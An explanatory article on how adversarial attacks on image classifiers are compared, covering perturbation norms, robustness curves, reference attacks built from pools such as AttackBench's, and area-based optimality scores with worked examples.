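# Reference baselines and ranking metrics for evaluating adversarial attacks

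## What does it mean for one adversarial attack to be better than another?

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The standard target is an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attack might change the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier labels it a truck. Researchers run attacks mostly to measure a model's robustness, which is how large a change it can withstand before it makes a mistake.

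Papers that introduce adversarial attacks usually report an improvement on earlier ones, but past comparisons used different models, measures of success and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks through a common test. Attacks are also hard to grade because the smallest change that would fool a given model is usually unknown. One remedy is to pool many attacks, take the best result that any of them finds, and score each attack by its distance from that result. Researchers went to this trouble because simpler measures often rank the same two attacks differently.

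### Inputs, perturbations and their size

A classifier takes an input *x*, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image, *x* is a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If *y* is the correct label and δ is the change to the input, called the perturbation, then *x* + δ is an adversarial example when the classifier predicts any class other than *y* and all pixel values still lie between 0 and 1. This is the untargeted definition, which most comparisons of attacks use. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, for instance getting a malware detector to label a malicious file as harmless.

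A norm gives the size of the perturbation as a single number. Suppose an attack raises one pixel value by 0.3, raises another by 0.4 and leaves the rest alone. The four usual norms then give four different sizes:

- ℓ0 counts the changed values, so the size is 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes, so the size is 0.7.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, so the size is 0.5.
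- ℓ∞ takes the largest single change, so the size is 0.4.

An attack does well under ℓ0 if it changes very few pixels, however drastically, and under ℓ∞ if it changes no pixel by much, even if it changes all of them. Researchers dispute whether any of these norms tracks what a person would notice, particularly for data other than images, as Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues acknowledge in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022). Researchers still use the norms, and most attacks work with one or two specific ones.

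The attacks discussed here are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model. The attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how each class score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Other attackers can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, or must attack a substitute model and hope the result carries over. Sheatsley and colleagues focus on white-box attacks as the worst case, because an attacker with full access can find the smallest perturbations.

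Such attacks come in two families. A fixed-budget attack starts from a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that counts as allowed, and looks inside that limit for the perturbation that makes the model most wrong:

$$\text{minimise } L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here *L* is a loss that is high while the model answers correctly and falls as the model gets closer to an error, and *p* is the chosen norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known example. It repeatedly steps along the gradient and moves the input back into the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside.

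A minimum-norm attack exchanges the goal and the constraint. It looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error:

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the model's answer on } x+\delta \text{ being wrong}$$

Minimum-norm attacks face the harder problem because whether the model errs is a yes-or-no condition, which provides no useful gradient. Every such attack needs a way around this. DeepFool approximates the model's decision boundary, the surface where its answer switches from one class to another, and projects the input onto that surface. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) combines the size of the perturbation and a penalty for correct answers into one loss, and has to find a good balance between the two.

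A fixed-budget attack yields a success or failure for each input at one budget, while a minimum-norm attack yields a distance for each input. A fixed-budget attack can also yield distances if it is run repeatedly in a binary search over ε for each input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, suggests this procedure to save computation.

### The robustness curve

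Once there is a distance for every input, an attack's whole performance against a model fits into one curve. Let *d(x)* be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for input *x*. It is zero if the model already gets *x* wrong without any help, and infinite if the attack found nothing. For a test set *D*, the robustness curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[\,d(x) > \varepsilon\,]$$

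where the symbol 𝟙 contributes 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. In words, ρ(ε) is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly when the attack may use perturbations up to size ε. At ε = 0 this is simply the model's accuracy on unaltered data. Some papers call the same object a security evaluation curve or a robustness-perturbation curve.

Suppose a model correctly classifies all three inputs in a test set, and the smallest perturbations that fool it on these inputs have sizes 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The true curve stays at 100% accuracy until the perturbation budget reaches 0.2, where accuracy drops to two thirds. It drops to one third at 0.5 and to zero at 0.9. The curve is a staircase with one step per input, and with thousands of inputs it looks smooth.

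An actual attack has to search for these distances. It can overestimate them but never underestimate them, because any successful perturbation proves that a change of that size is enough. Each step of the attack's staircase therefore sits at its true position or to the right of it, and the curve lies on or above the true one. Say that attack A finds perturbations of size 0.3, 0.5 and 1.4 for the three inputs. A tester who used A with a budget of 0.25 would report 100% accuracy, although a perturbation of 0.2 breaks one of the inputs. The weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that high accuracy under attack can come from a strong defence or a poor attack, and that one can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

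A lower curve therefore means a better attack. If one attack's curve lies below another's at every budget, any reasonable measure would rank it at least as high. But curves often cross, and then the ranking depends on how one reduces each curve to a single number.

### Single-number measures

Suppose that attack B, run on the same three inputs, finds perturbations of size 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. B does as well as possible on the first and third inputs and badly on the second, while A does as well as possible only on the second. The usual measures then split between them:

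| Measure | True minimum | Attack A | Attack B | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs broken at ε = 0.25 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | B |
| Inputs broken at ε = 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | A |
| Inputs broken at ε = 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |
| Median distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | A |
| Mean distance | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.63 | B |
| Budget that brings accuracy to zero | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | B |

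The first three rows are success rates at a fixed budget, probably the most familiar measure. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of pixel brightness. A success rate at that budget doesn't show how well an attack does at any other, and a different budget ε can reverse the order of the attacks, as it does twice in the table.

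Rankings of real defences show the same instability as rankings of attacks. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that serves as the standard test for defended models, to re-rank defences at a range of budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten models for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, moved by at least two. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one model kept 71.1% accuracy and another kept 58.9%, but the second was more accurate at larger budgets. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) had already used robustness curves, in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, to argue that measurements at single points miss properties essential to a reliable comparison. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposed plotting accuracy against the whole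 range of budgets for much the same reason.

The term "success rate" has two meanings. Cinà and colleagues divide the number of successes by the size of the whole test set, and an input that the model already misclassifies counts as a success at zero distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* divides by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model has 90% accuracy on clean data and 45% under attack, the same attack run has a success rate of 55% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

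Without a limit ε on perturbation size, success rate can't be used to rank correctly applied attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that an unbounded attack should always reach 100% success, if only by turning the input into a genuine picture of something else. A lower rate is a sign that someone has applied the attack incorrectly, so checking for 100% success helps find bugs. The paper recommends measuring the distance that such attacks need instead.

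In an extreme case reported by Cinà and colleagues, one implementation of DeepFool found an ℓ2 adversarial example for every input to a CIFAR-10 model whose defence works by obscuring its gradients. But its perturbations were far larger than they needed to be, so it scored only 0.9 on a scale where 100 means matching the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each input.

Minimum-norm attacks are usually compared by distance, but averaging distances has its own problems. The median is the budget at which the attack has broken half the inputs, so results on the harder half do not affect it. In the table, A's median is perfect even though its perturbation for the third input is over 50% larger than necessary. The mean includes every input, but it is sensitive to a few very large values and is not finite if the attack fails on even one input. Averaging over successes only is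 worse, because an attack can appear better than the theoretical optimum by failing. If B had failed on the third input, its mean over the other two would be 0.5, lower than both its actual mean of 0.63 and the optimal mean of 0.53.

Papers on the two families also report different metrics, typically a success rate at some ε for fixed-budget attacks and a median perturbation size for minimum-norm attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) lists these incompatible criteria, along with inconsistent implementations and unequal computing budgets, among the reasons results from different papers are hard to compare.

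### DeepFool and FAB on MNIST

The last row of the table corresponds to a measure the field has long used, the budget an attack needs to reduce the model's accuracy to roughly zero. An experiment by Sheatsley and colleagues shows that this measure can fail badly.

They observed that existing attacks consist of largely interchangeable parts, such as a loss function, an optimiser and a rule for choosing which pixels to change. By recombining these parts, they obtained 576 attacks (568 of them new), 192 for each of the norms ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They ran each attack for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials on a classifier for MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. They then ranked the attacks within each norm by the median budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%. An attack that never brought accuracy that low counted as needing an infinite budget.

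One of the new combinations ranked first among the ℓ2 attacks, with a normalised budget of 0.12. CW ranked 69th out of 192, with a budget of 0.24. DeepFool and the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which is similar to DeepFool but also pulls each successful perturbation back towards the original input, ranked 136th and 137th, both with infinite budgets.

The robustness curves gave a completely different impression. Under DeepFool and FAB, accuracy dropped sharply with hardly any increase in budget, while under CW it declined at a moderate pace. Sheatsley and colleagues judged DeepFool and FAB clearly superior on visual inspection and admitted that the ranking had confused them. Both attacks had broken nearly every input at a very small budget but left just enough unbroken to keep accuracy from falling below 1%.

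A threshold of this kind makes the outcome depend entirely on the hardest inputs. An attack that breaks 9,900 of MNIST's 10,000 test images with tiny perturbations and fails on the other 100 leaves accuracy at exactly 1%, so it gets the same infinite budget as an attack that breaks none. Only the first 88 attacks in the ranking succeeded. The remaining 104 all tied at infinity, so the measure gives no reason to rank any of them above the others, including those at 136 and 137.

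The measure has some merit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats it as a sign of misapplication when an attack cannot break some inputs however large the budget, and a tester would want to know about that. Reporting such a failure separately seems sensible, but ranking the attack below 135 others because of it is much harder to defend. Sheatsley and colleagues drew the same lesson, criticising the "race to 0 % accuracy" and arguing for measures that account for the entire range of budgets.

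The 2022 result compared versions of DeepFool and FAB rebuilt from the common set of parts. These versions differed only in their optimiser, which probably explains why their curves practically coincided. Later tests with standard implementations supersede that result and separate the two attacks clearly. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, FAB scores 96.8 on Cinà and colleagues' scale and DeepFool scores 67.2. Both had a 100% success rate with no limit on the perturbation, so that figure would not have distinguished them. Part of the gap arises because FAB made more than 1,800 queries per input, while DeepFool stopped after about 160, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the model. None of the single-number measures in the table accounts for the number of queries.

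Using full curves instead of single numbers would have prevented the odd MNIST ranking, but it does not settle how good an attack is. Cinà and colleagues point out that success rates and median distances do not show how far an attack is from the best possible result, and that comparing a new attack with a handful of competitors does not show this either. An attack with a median distance of 0.5 might have found the smallest perturbation for every input, or it might have overshot on all of them while its rivals overshot by more. We can tell these cases apart in the three-input example because the table lists the true minima, but for a real neural network these are normally unknown.

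## How is a reference attack built from many attacks?

Because the minima are unknown, researchers use a reference attack, a hypothetical attack that combines the best results from an entire pool of attacks. They use its robustness curve as the baseline for judging each attack in the pool.

There are two ways to combine the results of many attacks. At each perturbation budget, Sheatsley and colleagues take the lowest accuracy that any single attack reaches on the whole test set, which gives a lower envelope. For each input, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, which gives a per-sample minimum, and Scionis and colleagues do the same. The two methods can produce different curves from the same attacks and inputs.

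### Assembling the pool

The quality of a reference is limited by the attacks it is built from. Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining parts of known ones. Each attack is defined by six choices, which they sort into two groups. The *surface* is the landscape an attack moves over, computed from the model's gradients. The *traveler* is the procedure for moving across it.

| Group | Choice | Options |
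|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss function | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner loss, difference of logits ratio, or the correct class's score by itself |
| Surface | Saliency map | The rule from JSMA, the rule from DeepFool, or none |
| Surface | Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Traveler | Random restart | On or off |
| Traveler | Change of variables | On or off |
| Traveler | Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent, Adam, Momentum Best Start, or Backward Stochastic Gradient Descent |

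Every surface starts from the model's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel influences each class score. The loss function condenses this table into one gradient. One loss is cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training. Another is the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. A saliency map then reweights the pixels by a rule of thumb, such as the one from the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Approach (JSMA), an older ℓ0 attack that looks for the most influential pixel at each step.

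The norm determines how the attack turns the gradient into a step. Under ℓ∞ the attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so nearly every pixel moves by the same amount. Under ℓ2 it scales the whole gradient to length one, which preserves the relative sizes of the pixels' gradients. Under ℓ0 it changes only the pixel with the largest gradient.

On the traveler side, a random restart shifts the input by a random amount before the search begins, which can keep the search from getting stuck in a poor spot. The change of variables comes from CW. Instead of searching for the perturbation δ directly, the attack searches for a variable *w* with

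$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack never has to clip pixels to the valid range. The optimiser determines how the attack uses the gradient from one step to the next. Adam adapts the step size for each pixel, Momentum Best Start carries over part of the previous step, and the backward method comes from FAB.

Four losses, three saliency options and three norms make 36 surfaces. Two restart settings, two change-of-variables settings and four optimisers make 16 travelers. Pairing every surface with every traveler gives 576 attacks. Some of the known attacks among them are closely related. For instance, PGD is the older Basic Iterative Method with random restart switched on.

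Mechanical recombination also produces some bad attacks. For example, a random restart alters pixels across the image, so under ℓ0 it uses up most of the budget before the search starts. Such attacks take computing time but don't make the reference worse, because the minimum over the pool excludes their results wherever another attack does better.

A more serious concern is that the familiar attacks in this pool are not always as strong as the originals. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed the constant that balances the two parts of the CW loss at 1, because searching for a good value, as the original attack does, would have made CW far too slow to compare with the others on computing time. They also left out the specialised versions of CW and DeepFool for norms other than ℓ2. A reference built from this pool may therefore miss perturbations that the original attacks would find.

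However, all 576 attacks competed under each norm, including attacks designed for a different one. This seems to have been worthwhile, since attacks with ℓ∞ steps did better than attacks with ℓ2 steps in 21 of 42 statistically significant comparisons under an ℓ2 budget.

Cinà and colleagues collected existing attack code and, for each CIFAR-10 model, ran 6 implementations under ℓ0, 21 under ℓ1, 42 under ℓ2 and 33 under ℓ∞. The ℓ0 reference therefore draws on far fewer attempts than the ℓ2 reference. A pool may hold several libraries' versions of the same attack, so the number of distinct attacks can be lower than these counts.

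Scionis and colleagues started with seven minimum-norm attacks, not all of which support every norm, and ran each one in several ways. They ran each attack once untargeted and once towards each of the nine wrong classes that the model considered most likely. If an attack allows random starting points, they ran it five more times. They counted any error as a success, even if a run aimed at "truck" ended up at "ship", because the target was only meant to change the search path, and a different path sometimes leads to a smaller perturbation.

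### The lower envelope

Sheatsley and colleagues call an attack optimal if, at every budget, it brings accuracy at least as low as every other attack. Some researchers had suggested that PGD might be optimal for certain applications. None of the 576 attacks met the definition, so Sheatsley and colleagues defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA), a theoretical attack that switches between attacks in the pool as the budget changes. The name refers to the Pareto frontier, the set of trade-offs where lowering accuracy further requires a larger budget.

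The formal definition is

$$\text{PEA} = \bigcup_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \left\{ \underset{x_A,\; A \in \mathcal{A}}{\arg\min}\; \text{Acc}(f(x_A), y) \;\middle|\; B(p, \theta, x_A) \le b \right\}$$

*𝓑* is a list of budgets, *𝓐* is the attack pool, *f* is the model, *y* is the correct labels, and *x_A* is the whole set of adversarial examples that attack *A* produced. *B* is the size of the perturbation plus θ times the computing time. For each budget *b*, the formula selects the set on which the model is least accurate, among those with *B* no greater than *b*. The usual case, and the one that matters here, is θ = 0, where *B* is just the perturbation size.

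In terms of robustness curves, the result is

$$\rho_{\text{env}}(\varepsilon) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)$$

To draw the envelope, one plots every attack's curve on the same axes and traces the lowest one at each budget. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with three attacks. One is lowest at small budgets and another at larger ones, so the envelope follows the first and then switches to the second. The third is never lowest, so it doesn't affect the envelope.

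No attack was optimal, which justifies using a combined reference but gives little indication of how much the combination gains. An attack is not optimal if it loses even narrowly at a single budget, so one that trails the envelope slightly over part of the range could still be nearly as good as the PEA in practice.

The paper also does not explain how to draw the individual curves when thousands of perturbations differ in size, since the formula uses one cost for the whole set of examples. One reading is that an input counts as broken at budget ε only if its own perturbation is no larger than ε, which gives the robustness curve defined earlier. Another is that each iteration yields one point, with the average perturbation size on one axis and accuracy on the other, but the average can be within the budget even when some perturbations are well above it. The comparison below uses the first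 reading.

### The per-sample minimum

The second construction goes one level down. If *d_a(x)* is the distance that attack *a* found for input *x*, the reference distance for that input is

$$d^*(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x)$$

The reference curve ρ\*(ε) is then the share of inputs for which *d\*(x)* is larger than ε.

Cinà and colleagues call the resulting hypothetical attack the "best empirical attack". Scionis and colleagues adopt their construction and call it the "attack frontier".

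This method needs a distance for every input, so Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack as a binary search over ε. They also save the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation from each run, because many implementations return the last one found, which may have a larger perturbation than an earlier one.

A small example shows how the two references differ. Suppose attack A fools a model on three inputs with perturbations of size 1, 5 and 6, while attack B needs 3, 2 and 6 for the same inputs. The per-sample minimum takes the smaller distance for each input, so the reference distances are 1 (from A), 2 (from B) and 6 (from either). The table gives the share of inputs still classified correctly. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

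| Budget | Attack A | Attack B | Lower envelope | Per-sample minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 to 5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 to 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The references differ for budgets from 2 up to 3, where A breaks only the first input and B breaks only the second. Each attack leaves two thirds of the inputs correct, so the lower envelope is also two thirds. The per-sample minimum counts both successes, which leaves one third correct.

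The per-sample minimum can never be above the lower envelope, whatever the pool. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any input *x* and any attack *a* in the pool, *d\*(x)* ≤ *d_a(x)*, because a minimum is no larger than any of the values it comes from. If *d\*(x)* exceeds ε, then *d_a(x)* must exceed it too. Every input that survives the reference attack at budget ε therefore also survives attack *a*.
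2. The share of inputs that survive the reference attack is then no larger than the share that survive *a*, so ρ\*(ε) ≤ ρ_a(ε).
3. This holds for every attack in the pool, including whichever has the lowest accuracy at ε. Hence ρ\*(ε) ≤ ρ_env(ε).

The two curves meet at a given budget exactly when one attack breaks every input that any attack in the pool breaks. In the example, A does this for budgets between 1 and 2, and B does it for budgets between 3 and 5. The gap is widest when attacks succeed on different inputs. If two attacks break non-overlapping halves of a test set, the lower envelope is at 50% accuracy while the per-sample minimum is at zero.

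### Choosing between the two

Sheatsley and colleagues describe the PEA as an upper bound on attack performance, which is true for each attack in the pool alone but not for an attacker who runs several of them. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 2.5 could try both A and B on each input and keep whichever works. That would break two of the three inputs and beat the PEA.

Such an attacker is realistic in the white-box setting, since anyone with full access to the model and the correct labels can check whether an attempt succeeded and measure how large a change it used. The per-sample minimum is therefore better for estimating worst-case robustness than the lower envelope, which discards successes that attacks in the pool have already achieved.

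The per-sample minimum requires a lot of computation. AttackBench allows each attack up to 2,000 queries per input, so the 42 implementations in the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 pool can use up to 84,000 in total. Each attack is therefore compared with a reference that has many times its query budget. Even a strong attack may fall short of this reference because no single method does well on every input.

The lower envelope suits the narrower question of which single attack to run at a known budget. If an attack touches the envelope at that budget, no other attack in the pool does better on the test set as a whole. When the reference is the per-sample minimum, an attack can be the best single choice at every budget and still fall short of it.

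Randomness also affects the two published methods differently. Many attacks start from a random point, and a lucky run may find an unusually small perturbation. Sheatsley and colleagues reported medians over ten trials, so one lucky run has little influence. A per-sample minimum keeps the lucky result. This is appropriate for bounding the true minimum, since a successful perturbation counts no matter how the attack found it, but it is a poor measure of an attack's typical performance.

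### Adding a new attack

If every new attack required rerunning the old ones, a growing pool would soon become too expensive to maintain. The minimum makes this unnecessary. When a new attack finds distance *d_new(x)* for an input, the updated reference is

$$d^*_{\text{updated}}(x) = \min\left(d^*(x),\, d_{\text{new}}(x)\right)$$

Updating the reference requires running only the new attack and making one comparison per input. The old reference distance already summarizes the distances from all the earlier attacks, so those are needed only in the next step. There, Cinà and colleagues use the stored robustness curves of the earlier attacks to recalculate those attacks' scores against the new reference.

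The update requires matching each new distance to the right input. Suppose the reference distances from attacks A and B are 1, 2 and 6 for three inputs, and a new attack C needs perturbations of size 6, 1 and 2 for the same inputs. These are the same numbers in a different order, so C's robustness curve is identical to the reference curve, and comparing only the curves would suggest that C adds nothing. But taking the smaller distance for each input gives 1, 1 and 2, which lowers the budget that breaks all three inputs from 6 to 2.

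Cinà and colleagues write that the current reference curve alone is enough to assess a new attack. This is true for scoring the attack against the existing reference, but updating a per-sample minimum requires the individual distances, which AttackBench keeps. It labels each input with a hash, a short code computed from the image, so results can be matched even when two people process the images in a different order. Researchers can also use the hashes to detect whether someone has used a different subset or an altered copy of the dataset, and to share results without redistributing images they may not have the right to share.

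A contributor can run a new attack on their own machine and upload a file with the hashes, distances, query counts and running times. Unlike running times, distances don't depend on the hardware, so results from different machines can go into one reference. Because the reference takes the minimum distance, a faulty file that reported too small a distance would lower the reference and make every other attack look worse. AttackBench's own code removes one source of mistakes by computing each distance from the original and altered images. But the file that Cinà and colleagues describe doesn't include the altered images, so a reader couldn't verify a suspicious distance from the file alone.

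Scionis and colleagues recorded the best distance so far after every 10 queries, up to 1,000 queries per run, on 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. From these records, one can work out the reference for a lower query limit without rerunning anything. The initial setup takes considerable computation because every attack has to run on every model, but each later addition requires only its own runs.

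If the setup stays the same, adding an attack can't make the reference looser. Each input keeps its old distance or gets a smaller one, so the curve stays where it is or moves down. The same is true of the lower envelope, since adding a curve can't raise the lowest line. Giving an existing attack more queries also has this effect, provided that the attack continues the same run and keeps its best result. Scionis and colleagues use this to reject weak defences early. If a new defence already looks less robust than an established one after a short test, more queries can't make it look more robust.

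The guarantee holds only when attacks are added to the pool and nothing else changes. A different sample of images may be harder to attack, and a retrained model has its own distances. Lowering the query limit can remove perturbations that an attack found late in its run. Removing an attack, for instance after discovering a bug that produced invalid examples, can also raise the reference. In each case the old and new references measure different things, so a rise in the curve does not mean that the attacks have become weaker.

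## How does the area between two curves become a score?

The vertical distance between an attack's robustness curve and the reference curve changes with the perturbation budget, so researchers add it up over the whole range of budgets to get the area between the curves.

### The area between an attack and the lower envelope

Sheatsley and colleagues use this area directly. For an attack *a*, it is

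$$G_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \left(\rho_a(\varepsilon) - \rho_{\text{env}}(\varepsilon)\right) d\varepsilon$$

where ε0 is the cut-off, the budget at which the calculation stops.

In the earlier example with three inputs, attack A needs perturbations of size 1, 5 and 6, and attack B needs 3, 2 and 6. The cut-off is a budget of 6, where all the curves reach zero. A's curve coincides with the lower envelope except between budgets 3 and 5, where A leaves two thirds of the inputs correct and the envelope is at one third. This gap is 2 wide and 1/3 high, so its area is 0.667. B's curve is above the envelope only between budgets 1 and 2, again by one third, so its area is 0.333, which makes B the better attack by this measure.

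An area of zero would mean that no other attack in the pool gets accuracy lower at any budget. An attack that follows the envelope at small budgets and then drifts away from it accumulates area over the rest of the range. Sheatsley and colleagues wanted the score to separate attacks that always do well from those that only sometimes do, and they acknowledge that this favours stable attacks.

A raw area depends on the units used to measure perturbations. Expressing the same perturbations in units one-tenth the size makes every area ten times as large. Areas also tend to be larger on models that take larger perturbations to break. An area of 0.667 therefore means little unless we know the model, the norm and the range of budgets.

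Sheatsley and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking the attacks by area in each setting, such as each dataset, and comparing the rankings instead of the areas. They use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Ranks have no units, but they also don't show how large the differences are, so an attack in tenth place may be almost as good as the one in ninth or far worse.

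### AttackBench's optimality score

Cinà and colleagues wanted a number that they could compare across models. They start with the area under a single attack's curve:

$$\text{AUREC}_a(\varepsilon_0) = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

AUREC stands for "area under the robustness evaluation curve", the name Cinà and colleagues use in the version of their paper published at AAAI 2025. The extended version replaces "robustness" with "security" and abbreviates the same quantity as AUSEC. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

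The reference is the per-sample minimum, and the cut-off ε0 is the smallest budget at which the reference attack leaves no input correctly classified. This makes ε0 the largest of the reference distances. Every attack on a given model gets the same cut-off, and the part of its curve beyond ε0 doesn't count. The definition assumes that at least one attack in the pool breaks each input, because otherwise the reference curve would never reach zero.

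Next comes a rectangle with height ρ(0), the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and width ε0. This box is the area under the curve of an attack that achieves nothing before the cut-off. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has 95% clean accuracy and a cut-off of 2.5, for which the box has an area of 2.375. A useful attack removes part of the box by pushing accuracy down. The optimality score is the area that the attack removes, divided by the area that the reference removes:

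$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUREC}_a(\varepsilon_0)}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{AUREC}_{*}(\varepsilon_0)}$$

The asterisk marks the reference attack. Cinà and colleagues call this score local optimality because it concerns one model. Scionis and colleagues keep the formula but rename the score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI). Both papers usually print it as a percentage.

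In the example, the model classifies all three inputs correctly, so the box has an area of 1 × 6 = 6. The areas under the curves are 4 for A, 3.667 for B and 3 for the reference. The scores are then

$$\xi_A = \frac{6 - 4}{6 - 3} = 0.667 \qquad \xi_B = \frac{6 - 3.667}{6 - 3} = 0.778$$

In the original formula, Cinà and colleagues print ρ(ε0) where their text describes the clean accuracy, ρ(0). The reference curve is at zero when the budget is ε0, so if we read the printed symbol as a point on that curve, the box has zero area and A's score becomes 4/3. Worse attacks would then get higher scores. Scionis and colleagues print ρ(0).

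### The area as an average distance

The area under a robustness curve has a simpler meaning than the integral suggests. Consider one input for which the attack found distance *d*. This input counts as correctly classified at every budget below *d* and as broken from *d* onwards. Its contribution to the area is therefore a strip of height 1 that ends at *d*, or at the cut-off if *d* is larger:

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \mathbb{1}[\,d > \varepsilon\,]\, d\varepsilon = \min(d,\, \varepsilon_0)$$

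The robustness curve is the average of these strips over the test set, so

$$\text{AUREC}_a(\varepsilon_0) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \min\left(d_a(x),\, \varepsilon_0\right)$$

The area is the mean distance the attack found, with every distance capped at the cut-off ε0. An input the model already misclassifies counts as zero, and an input the attack never breaks counts as ε0. For A, this gives (1 + 5 + 6)/3 = 4, the same as the area under the curve.

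The cap solves the problem that failed inputs cause for ordinary mean distances. Each failure counts as the largest possible value, so the mean stays finite and an attack can't improve its score by failing.

We can rewrite the optimality score in the same way. The box is the average of ε0 over the inputs that the model classifies correctly, with zero for the others. If *C* is the set of correctly classified inputs, subtracting the areas leaves

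$$\xi_a = \frac{\sum_{x \in C} \max\left(\varepsilon_0 - d_a(x),\, 0\right)}{\sum_{x \in C} \left(\varepsilon_0 - d^*(x)\right)}$$

The unused part of an attack's budget on an input is the cut-off ε0 minus the distance the attack found. The score is the attack's total unused budget over all inputs divided by the reference's total.

| | Reference | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving on input 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
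| Saving on input 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Saving on input 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Optimality score | 1 | 0.667 | 0.778 |

This form shows that including clean accuracy keeps inputs the model already gets wrong from affecting the score. Suppose we add a fourth input of this kind. The area under A's curve falls from 4 to 3, although A has not improved. The box also shrinks from 6 to 4.5 and the reference area from 3 to 2.25, so A's score is still 0.667.

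The score penalizes absolute overshoot, so finding a perturbation of size 2 where 1 would do counts against an attack as much as finding 5 where 4 would do, even though the first is twice as large as necessary. An attack can also gain more on easy inputs than on hard ones. In the example, the first input accounts for five of the nine units that an attack could save, and the third for none.

### What scores of 1 and 0 mean

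No attack in the pool can beat the reference on any input, because the reference takes the smallest distance each time. An attack's total saving therefore equals the reference's only if the savings match on every input, so a score of 1 means that the attack found the smallest known perturbation each time. The one exception is an input whose reference distance is exactly the cut-off, because the reference saves nothing there. If the third input is such a case, an attack that found distances of 1 and 2 for the first two inputs and failed on the third would still score 1. This hardly matters on a test set of 10,000 images.

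A score of 0 means that the attack found no perturbation below the cut-off for any input that the model originally classified correctly, though it may have found larger ones. The version of DeepFool discussed earlier fooled a gradient-obscuring model on every input but scored 0.9 out of 100. The total amount by which its perturbations fell below the cut-off was less than 1% of the reference's total, so they were rarely much smaller than the cut-off.

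Some published scores do not fit this definition. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, Cinà and colleagues list one library's version of Auto-PGD (APGD), a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, with one forward pass per input, no backward passes and a success rate of 5.2%. These figures suggest that it "succeeded" only on images the model already misclassified. By the formula it should score close to 0, but its listed score is 66.2. Perhaps the benchmark recorded distances that the success rate does not reflect, or the calculation treated failed inputs differently. Scores for attacks with very low success rates may therefore be unreliable.

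The upper limit of 1 holds only for attacks that belong to the pool. Suppose a new attack C finds distances 1, 1 and 6. It saves 10 units in total, so it would score 10/9, or 1.11, against the old reference. AttackBench first updates the reference and then recalculates every score. C's score becomes 1, while A drops from 0.667 to 0.6 and B from 0.778 to 0.7. Neither A nor B has become weaker, so scores from different versions of the pool aren't comparable.

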